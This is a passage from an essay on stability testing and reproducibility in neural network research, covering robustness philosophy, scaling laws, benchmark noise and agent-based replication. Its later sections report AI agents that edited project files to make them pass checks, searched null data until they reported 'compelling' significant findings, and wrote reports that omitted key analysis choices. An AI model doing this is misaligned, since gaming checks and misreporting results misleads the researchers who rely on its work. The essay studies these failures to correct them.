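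Wade went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that were widespread among them, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three, and five models contained all five. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection, so bias in favour of a conclusion can't explain the pattern. (Wade's beetles lived in a laboratory, so they show that group selection can be strong, not that it is common in nature.)

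Studies of neural networks run the same risk. Training runs with new seeds still share code, data and architecture. Several of the most informative studies of seeds, including Trott's, use the same *PolyPythias* models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of unrelated models.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made a more general objection to Levins in 1993. As Weisberg recounts it, a modeller may know that all the models are false, know that at least one is true, or not know either way. A result that all the models share is certain to be true only if at least one of them is true. But Levins wanted to use the method when every model was false. Orzack and Sober added that the models may agree only because of something they have in common.

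Levins replied that he had never meant to do without observation, which is used to choose the core assumptions and later to test the predictions. Weisberg defends the method as a way to establish that, other things being equal, a certain result will follow if a certain causal structure is present. Researchers still need evidence that the structure is present. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, argues that these replies miss the more important criticism, which is about independence. According to Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, most philosophers now accept that agreement between models is not enough by itself to confirm a claim about the world. Defenders of the method make the more modest claim that it can show a result doesn't depend on one particular false assumption.

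How much of this applies to neural networks depends on the kind of test. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, distinguishes the robustness of inferences, derivations, measurements and causal relationships, and warns against using arguments for one to support another. A retrained network is a real object that researchers can measure, whereas Levins's models were only descriptions of populations. Retraining therefore produces new observations, so it isn't open to the complaint that Levins was trying to confirm a claim without observations.

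The complaint is stronger against re-analyses of existing results, such as the many refits of the Chinchilla data. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen report Woodward's argument that agreement between such analyses justifies belief only if the set of assumptions is complete, which it practically never is. That standard seems too strict. A result that survives 20 different analyses is still more credible than one that survives a single analysis, as long as the 20 could have disagreed. But Houkes and Vaesen are right that the method can't confirm assumptions that all the analyses share. If every refit uses Chinchilla's formula, agreement between them isn't evidence for the formula.

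### Which changes could expose a mistake?

Philosophers have found it hard to say what makes tests independent. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, shows that the standard definitions from probability theory exclude some of the best examples in science. In 1827, for example, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first thought the movement was peculiar to one plant, so he tried pollen from others. He then tried powdered minerals to find out whether the movement came from some force in living things. The particles still moved. These experiments were not statistically independent, because they all used water, and a problem with the water could have affected every one of them.

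Schupbach instead asks which rival explanation a new test could rule out. The powdered minerals were useful because they ruled out living forces as an explanation, while testing a tenth species of pollen would have added little.

The same question is a good guide to choosing perturbations for neural networks:

| Rival explanation | Change that could expose it | Finding that changed |
|---|---|---|
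| The run was lucky or unlucky | New seeds | Accuracy in the Greek study |
| The metric creates the effect | A continuous metric | LaMDA's sudden jumps |
| The measurement creates the effect | Another activation function | Compression in hidden layers |
| The probe relies on a shortcut | Data in which the shortcut fails | Truth probes on negated statements |
| The method finds the effect in anything | Shuffled data | Convergence on global measures |

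Running 50 seeds could rule out only the first of these explanations for compression, and the mistake had a different source. On this view, ten more seeds would be much less useful than one new kind of change. Houkes and colleagues make a related point about models: results that survive a change of the whole modelling framework seem more valuable than results that survive new parameter settings, but they are also much rarer.

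The last row of the table also addresses the objection that a faulty procedure can be perfectly stable. A broken thermometer might show 20 °C in every room. Stability tests alone would never reveal the fault, because they check only that a result stays the same when it should. Researchers also need to check that the result changes when it should, for example by applying the procedure to data without the effect or to a network with random parameters.

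Brownian motion passed both kinds of check. It did not change with the lighting or the container, but it did change with the temperature and the size of the particles. Physicists could explain this pattern by the motion of molecules in the liquid, so it was much better evidence than unvarying results would have been.

Unstable results can also be informative. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which biologists called mesosomes. Biologists later found that these structures appeared only in samples prepared in certain ways, and concluded that the preparation had created them.

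### True findings that fail some tests

Strict tests also reject true findings. Suppose a true finding has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent checks and a false one has a 50% chance. Requiring a finding to pass all ten would reject about 99.9% of false findings, but also about 65% of true ones. Yu and Kumbier let the analyst decide how strict to be, because different questions call for protection against different errors.

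| Rule | True findings accepted | False findings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all ten checks | 35% | 0.1% |
| Pass at least eight | 93% | 5.5% |
| Pass at least one | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

The strictest rule discards about two-thirds of the true findings. It might be right for a safety claim that a company will rely on, but it would be wasteful in early research.

A true finding may be unstable because of noise. If one method is 1 point better than another on average and the standard deviation across seeds is also 1 point, a comparison of single runs picks the wrong winner about 24% of the time. The winner can change from one comparison to the next, but the average difference over many runs is stable.

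A finding may also fail a stability test because it holds only under certain conditions. Levins gives the example of a theorem that species with a higher natural rate of growth have smaller average populations. The theorem follows from a standard equation, but adding a term for predators can reverse the result. He concluded that the theorem is fragile and can't be stated as a biological fact. It could still be true where predators are absent.

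Wimsatt's description of the method allows for findings that hold only under some conditions. He says that after finding what stays the same, researchers should work out the conditions under which it does and explain any failures. The effect of a training technique that helps only small models may be just as real as that of one that helps every model, and the limit may suggest why the technique works.

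Researchers could rescue almost any claim by adding conditions after seeing the results, so each added condition needs a test on new data. A condition is also more credible if someone can explain it. For example, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count distorts the count more for small models than for large ones, because embeddings make up a larger share of a small model's parameters. Pearce and Song could therefore calculate in advance roughly how the omission would change the exponent of a scaling law.

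### When the spread is the finding

Sometimes researchers need to know about the instability itself. If a model learns a task in some runs and fails in others, the claim "the model scores 90%" is unstable, but "the model learns the task in about 30% of runs" may be stable. Researchers should then test the stability of the distribution of results instead of a single score.

A claim about a distribution of training runs can also fail to replicate. Suppose one group trains 200 models and 30% succeed. If another group repeats this with 200 new seeds, its success rate should nearly always be within about 9 percentage points of the first group's. A rate of 45% would be strong evidence that something other than the seed had changed.

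However, such claims need many more runs. With only ten runs in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 30-point gap. Researchers who have trained three models can report that the results varied, but they can't say much about the shape of the distribution.

### Prediction, intervention and theory

Prediction is the most familiar alternative to stability. Testing a model's predictions usually compares it with something outside the analysis, while a stability test shows how much the result depends on the researcher's choices. Yu and Kumbier don't treat the two as entirely separate, since dividing data into a training set and a test set is itself a perturbation of the data.

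For claims about quantities, a successful forecast of something new is usually the better evidence. When Marin's developers forecast the loss of a model that took 300 times as much compute, their scaling law could have failed in ways that refitting the old runs would not have shown. Prediction is much less decisive for claims about how a network works, because models with the same accuracy can work differently.

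Causal claims need to be tested by intervention. Yu and Kumbier write that causality implies predictability and stability over many experimental conditions, "but not vice versa". A barometer predicts storms reliably in many countries, but moving its needle won't change the weather. Yu and Kumbier therefore use predictability and stability to choose which hypotheses to test by experiment, not to replace the experiment. In one of their genetics projects, other scientists had already confirmed 80% of the two-way interactions that their method picked out. That is encouraging, but to tell how much stability contributed, we would need the same figure for a method that ignored it.

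Researchers can intervene on a neural network far more easily than on a cell, because they can change any activation and run the model again. An intervention is better evidence for a causal claim than a correlation is, but its result still needs stability tests, because one intervention is only a single case. For example, the effect of Marks and Tegmark's truth directions depended heavily on how the directions were calculated.

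A good theory can make many stability tests unnecessary. Weisberg points out that physicists can use Newtonian mechanics to work out how much error a simplification will cause. Ecologists have no comparable theory, so they compare several models. Neural network researchers are mostly in the same position as ecologists. Where they have some theory, as with the embeddings, they can calculate the effect of a choice without trying every alternative.

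Theory also helps researchers decide what to expect in other models. Trott suggests that mechanisms are more likely to be general if they clearly help with the training task. Attending to the previous token clearly helps a model predict the next one, so there is reason to expect it in models that nobody has examined. Such reasoning can mislead, as the compression theory did, so it can't replace tests.

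### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's standard for testing claims applies to all of these methods. She holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have exposed an error had there been one. Agreement with the data is not enough, because a weak test can produce agreement even when the claim is false.

By this standard, a stability test is only as good as its chance of revealing a mistake. Retraining with new seeds is a severe test of whether a result came from one lucky run, but it barely tests whether the metric produced the result. The standard also explains why researchers' choosing only gentle perturbations is a bad sign, even if each one is reasonable.

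Severity is probably the better general principle, since it covers forecasts and interventions as well as perturbations, but it is harder to apply. Researchers can calculate how often a test with five seeds would miss a given difference, but they can only guess how likely a new metric was to expose an error nobody has thought of. Stability tests are more practical because researchers can list what they changed and measure what happened.

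### Is stability the primary criterion?

"Primary" can mean the first test that a finding has to pass, or it can mean the evidence that counts most.

Yu and Kumbier call their three principles "minimum requirements" and describe stability as "the paramount consideration" in their workflow. When they compare models, however, they first discard those that predict badly, and test only the rest for stability. These positions are compatible because stability applies to every step of a project, including wording the question and cleaning the data, when there may be no model to make predictions.

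Testing stability first makes sense when the test takes little work. Researchers can score saved outputs with another metric in an afternoon, and may avoid spending months explaining a sudden jump that disappears under the new metric. It makes less sense to require 20 new training runs before trying a simple intervention that could refute the claim in a day.

The case for treating stability as the strongest evidence is weaker. A stability test mainly removes reasons for doubt. It can show that a result is not due to the choice of seed or metric, but it gives no direct evidence for researchers' preferred explanation. Forecasts and interventions can provide that evidence if their results would differ under rival explanations.

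Failing a stability test often matters more than passing one. One failure in an ordinary language model is enough to show that a claim about all language models is false as stated, while a claim that holds in ten models could still fail in an eleventh. Failures also need checking, because a bug in the new code can make a sound finding look unstable.

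## What can be tested when a model is too costly to retrain?

DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. One run of the largest model in *PolyPythias*, with 410 million parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 7.4 × 10²⁰. Training Chinchilla a second time would use as much compute as about 800 runs of the smaller model. All 50 *PolyPythias* runs together used about 2% of the compute for one Chinchilla run.

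If two training methods differ by as much as the standard deviation between runs, researchers need about 16 runs of each to detect the difference reliably. For a model the size of Chinchilla, that would mean 32 full training runs.

The computability principle in PCS is a practical detail for small models, but for large ones it limits which stability tests researchers can run. They can still vary the prompts and the metric, but not the seed, the training data or the architecture. A finding that has passed only the feasible tests is stable in a much narrower sense, so anyone who calls it stable should also list the changes they could not test.

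### Models that outsiders cannot retrain

Outsiders could not repeat the training of most leading models even with unlimited compute, because developers rarely publish the data and settings. *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (Alaa and Yu, 2024) extended PCS to this situation. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that other people adapt to particular tasks, such as summarising a patient's notes. In an ordinary medical study, one team cleans the data and fits the model, so that team can vary every choice. With a foundation model, the developer makes the early choices about data and training, and a hospital makes the later ones, such as how to word the prompt. The hospital can often use the model only through an online service, and the developer may keep updating it.

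Alaa and Yu want developers and hospitals to test their own choices. Developers would vary their choices as far as their compute allows and record the effect on performance. They would also disclose the data, how they cleaned it and the training settings, much as drug companies make disclosures to the US Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals would report how much the output changes with the prompt. Checking predictions is harder than in an ordinary study because a summary has no single right answer. Alaa and Yu therefore recommend building a growing collection of difficult test cases and having outside researchers try to make a model fail before its release.

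This division of labour is sensible, but a prompt that works well with one version of a model may work badly with the next, and neither side would discover this by testing only its own choices. The paper is also a short proposal without experiments, and its main remedy depends on developers agreeing to disclose what they now keep private.

### Substitutes for retraining

Researchers have several cheaper tests, which leave different questions open:

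| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many small runs | How much small models vary with the seed, data or settings | Whether large models vary in the same way |
| Saved checkpoints from one run | When a finding appears, and how much scores fluctuate late in training | Whether another run would turn out the same |
| Retraining part of a model | How much the retrained part adds to the variation | Anything that the original training fixed |
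| Other model families | Whether a finding holds widely | Which difference matters if it doesn't |
| Resampling the test questions | How much a score depends on the choice of questions | Variation from training |
| Other analysis choices | Whether the metric, prompt or fitted formula creates the result | Variation from training |

The last substitute is usually the best place to start, since it needs no training and has already changed some prominent conclusions. Rescoring LaMDA's answers removed the sudden jumps in its measured performance, and refitting Chinchilla's scaling law changed the recommended amount of data by a factor of about three. But outsiders need the original outputs or measurements to do this, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to read Chinchilla's results off a chart.

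Partial retraining can mislead if people treat it as a full rerun. For example, Zhao and colleagues trained 80 partly reset models, all from one original run.

Different model families serve as rough replicates and test a finding more broadly than new seeds do. But as *DataDecide* points out, released models differ in data, optimizer and design at once, so if a finding fails in one family, the reason is hard to identify. The families are also not fully independent, since their developers all train on much the same public web text.

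### How well do small runs predict large ones?

Developers already choose training data by training a small model on each candidate text, then training the large model on the text that produced the best small model. In earlier tests of this practice, researchers usually trained a large model only on the chosen text, so nobody knew whether a rejected text would have produced a better one.

The *DataDecide* team at the Allen Institute for AI trained models on 25 different text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter. The team planned three runs with different random seeds for each combination of text collection and size, or 1,050 models in total. To save compute, it stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the training at every size except the largest. The project still took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors,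 or about 94 years on a single processor.

The 25 collections form 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the text that gave better results at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average of ten benchmarks and three seeds. Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the better text in about 80% of pairs, and each of these models used about 2% of the compute of a large run. That is good accuracy for so little compute, but guessing would get 50% right, and the method would still choose the worse text in about 60 of the 300 pairs.

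Some of those apparent mistakes may not be real. For some texts, accuracy at the largest size had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the team can't be sure which of two texts with similar accuracy is better.

The team tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to small models of several sizes. None led to better choices of training text than ranking models of a single size with the same compute, even though a scaling law can predict that one text will overtake another as models grow.

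The largest *DataDecide* models also used only about as much compute as one 410-million-parameter *PolyPythias* run. The 80% figure applies to predictions across a roughly 50-fold increase in compute. Chinchilla used about 800 times as much compute as the largest *DataDecide* models, and nobody has tested predictions across that further increase in this way.

### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

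Small experiments work much better on some benchmarks than on others. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to identify the useful ones in advance. They defined two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across comparable models

noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of one model

In an invented example, models trained on different texts score between 40% and 50%, and the scores of a typical model's late checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the mean score is 45% both across models and across those checkpoints, the signal is 10/45, or 0.22, the noise is 0.5/45, or 0.011, and the ratio is 20. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio would be 2, and the ranking would depend largely on when training happened to stop.

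Heineman and colleagues tested this on 30 benchmarks, using the *DataDecide* models. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor of whether small models would pick the right training text, but their ratio was, with a correlation of 0.79. Signal depends on which models are compared, since adding one very bad training text would raise it. They got similar results with many other measures of spread.

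They measured noise from checkpoints because any developer with a single run can do the same. To check this shortcut, they trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters, and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the late checkpoints of one run. The R² between the two kinds of noise was 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would mean perfect prediction.

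Checkpoints can show which benchmarks are noisy, but not whether a particular run was unlucky. Two of the *PolyPythias* runs went wrong partway through training, and the late checkpoints of such a run may all give similarly low scores. The same problem arises when a model learns a skill with some seeds and not with others.

Resampling the questions cannot replace testing several checkpoints. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the choice of questions causes little error, but scores change a lot from one checkpoint to the next.

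Heineman and colleagues also tried to improve the ratio. Averaging the last few checkpoints raised the share of correct choices on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using only 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU worked better than using all 57. They suspected that the subjects with low ratios contain more faulty questions. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most known errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, which is weak evidence because about seven would be expected by chance.

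The largest difference came from changing the metric from the number of correct answers to the probability the model gave the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The table shows how often results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two texts would do better at 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, probability | Correct choices, usual score (%) | Correct choices, probability (%) |
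|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |

In *DataDecide*, small models scored by probability could predict which large models would write the most correct programs. The same method failed on mathematics, where predictions improved only when *DataDecide* scored the large models by probability too. The 90% for Minerva MATH in the last row therefore probably reflects success at predicting probabilities, which may not be what a developer who wants correct solutions needs to know.

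### What conferences ask and what researchers release

Authors complete a checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in which they state whether they report error bars or other evidence of statistical significance. They also state which source of variation the error bars capture, such as the initial parameters or how the data was split. But they may answer no if they give a reason, and the instructions list high computing costs as an example of a good one, so the exception covers the models whose variation researchers know least about.

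Conferences also seldom check the answers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Of these papers, 87 had released code, but the agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only eight. It reported 609 discrepancies, typically missing code or a method that differed from the paper's description. Machine learning researchers who reviewed 120 of them judged 10% to be wrong or trivial, so most of the agent's reports seem justified.

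*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and finds that the share releasing both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The improvement began before conferences introduced checklists, so the checklists can't be the main cause. These figures don't measure in how many papers researchers trained their models more than once.

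Public collections of repeated runs come mostly from a few research groups. They include Google's 25 copies of BERT, the *PolyPythias* runs, and two collections from the Allen Institute for AI, the *DataDecide* models and the 20 runs from *Signal and Noise*. None of these models has much more than a billion parameters.

Replication is gaining some recognition. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) is now an official NeurIPS track, with 16 accepted papers and Bin Yu among the invited speakers. The NeurIPS call for papers lists AI tools that replicate published research.

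### Can AI agents rerun published studies?

Rerunning a study takes people a lot of time, and AI agents could do much of the work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and tests whether its findings extend to new models or data. They applied it to 30 projects on the inner workings of neural networks, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

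More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. This figure overstates the problem, because the checklist also penalised needlessly repeated code, and one failure in any of three evaluations was enough for a project to count. Some failures were serious. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's. The evaluating agent got 0.72 and found that the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Another report described strong support for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's.

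Human experts found 87 failures in the same projects. The agent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on over 80% of checks, but on only about 45% when it couldn't run the code. It also made mistakes, and in early trials it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass. The comparison is fairly rough because each project had only one human reviewer, and the reviewers had helped write the paper.

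*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) gave agents the harder task of reproducing one preselected result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The study also fixed in advance how close an agent had to come to each result and how much computing time it could use. Four agents each tried every paper once.

| What the paper's authors had released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
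| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41 |
| Code and data | 33 | 27 |
| Data only | 33 | 15 |

Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their compute allowance, so lack of compute was not the main obstacle. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An attempt cost about $12, and each confirmed reproduction about $66.

In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method but got a number outside the permitted range. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made subtle errors or a different seed or processor changed the result. The original papers could have helped by reporting how much their results vary between seeds. Without that information, later replications are harder to interpret too.

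Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so stronger agents would probably do better than the ones they tested. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports scores of 100% for the best agent and 97.4% for the next four on CORE-Bench, where agents rerun code that is already known to work. Rerunning working code is therefore close to solved, unlike rebuilding a method from its description.

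Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a 19-day public challenge that covered many more papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from another large conference. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 (12%). It judged at least one claim false or contested in 23%. The rules gave as many points for refuting a claim as for reproducing it, which removed the usual extra reward for positive results. But separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single replication by an agent should not settle whether a claim is true.

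Reproduction has similar limits in social science. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that when agents had to write the code themselves, 75% to 91% of their estimates had the same sign as the original, and the strongest agents matched just over 40% of the numbers exactly. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) concludes that a description of the methods is enough to reproduce a study's main conclusions, but that reproducing its exact numbers requires the original code.

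Knowing the expected answer can also bias an agent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes some studies that nobody can reproduce because data are missing. Giving agents the published paper slightly improved their overall performance but biased their answers on the irreproducible studies. Anyone using an agent as an independent check should consider withholding the published result.

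Agents can repeat a study's original calculation and also test its stability. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied a language model to the data and code behind 4,452 economics studies. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices and tested how sensitive the results were to other choices. A similar service for neural network research could rescore saved outputs and refit published curves on a scale no human team could manage.

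### Cheap reanalysis and selective reporting

An agent that can test a result in 100 ways can also search 100 analyses for the most impressive result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, while a valid test at the 5% level would do so 5% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

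Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that would be impossible with human analysts. They reset the agent and run it again on many subsamples of the data, then calculate:

λ = (how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable) / (how often it chooses that analysis overall)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by λ corrects for the selection. An agent that would have chosen the same analysis whatever the result has a λ of 1, so its p-value doesn't change. In a re-analysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, one agent tried to limit its own search but still had a λ of 2.42, which would raise a reported p of 0.03 to 0.07. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to about 5%.

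The correction covers only the agent's choices. If a researcher dislikes the answer and rewrites the prompt, λ will not reflect that change. The method also needs a p-value, which many claims about neural networks don't have, including most claims about exponents and circuits.

Fixing the question in advance helps less than one might expect. When Miao and colleagues gave agents opposite beliefs, the agents' conclusions diverged even when the researchers specified exactly which quantity to estimate. The bias came from both the analyses the agents tried and the one they picked at the end. A useful plan therefore has to fix the stability target, the list of analyses, and the rule for reporting them.

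*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for such plans, designed for studies that use language models as experimental subjects. It warns that cheap runs can make the search for a good result routine and largely invisible. If a model will be trained only once, it is best to register a plan before training ends, as Marin's developers did with their loss forecasts. Researchers who decide what to test after the release may already have seen many of the model's results.
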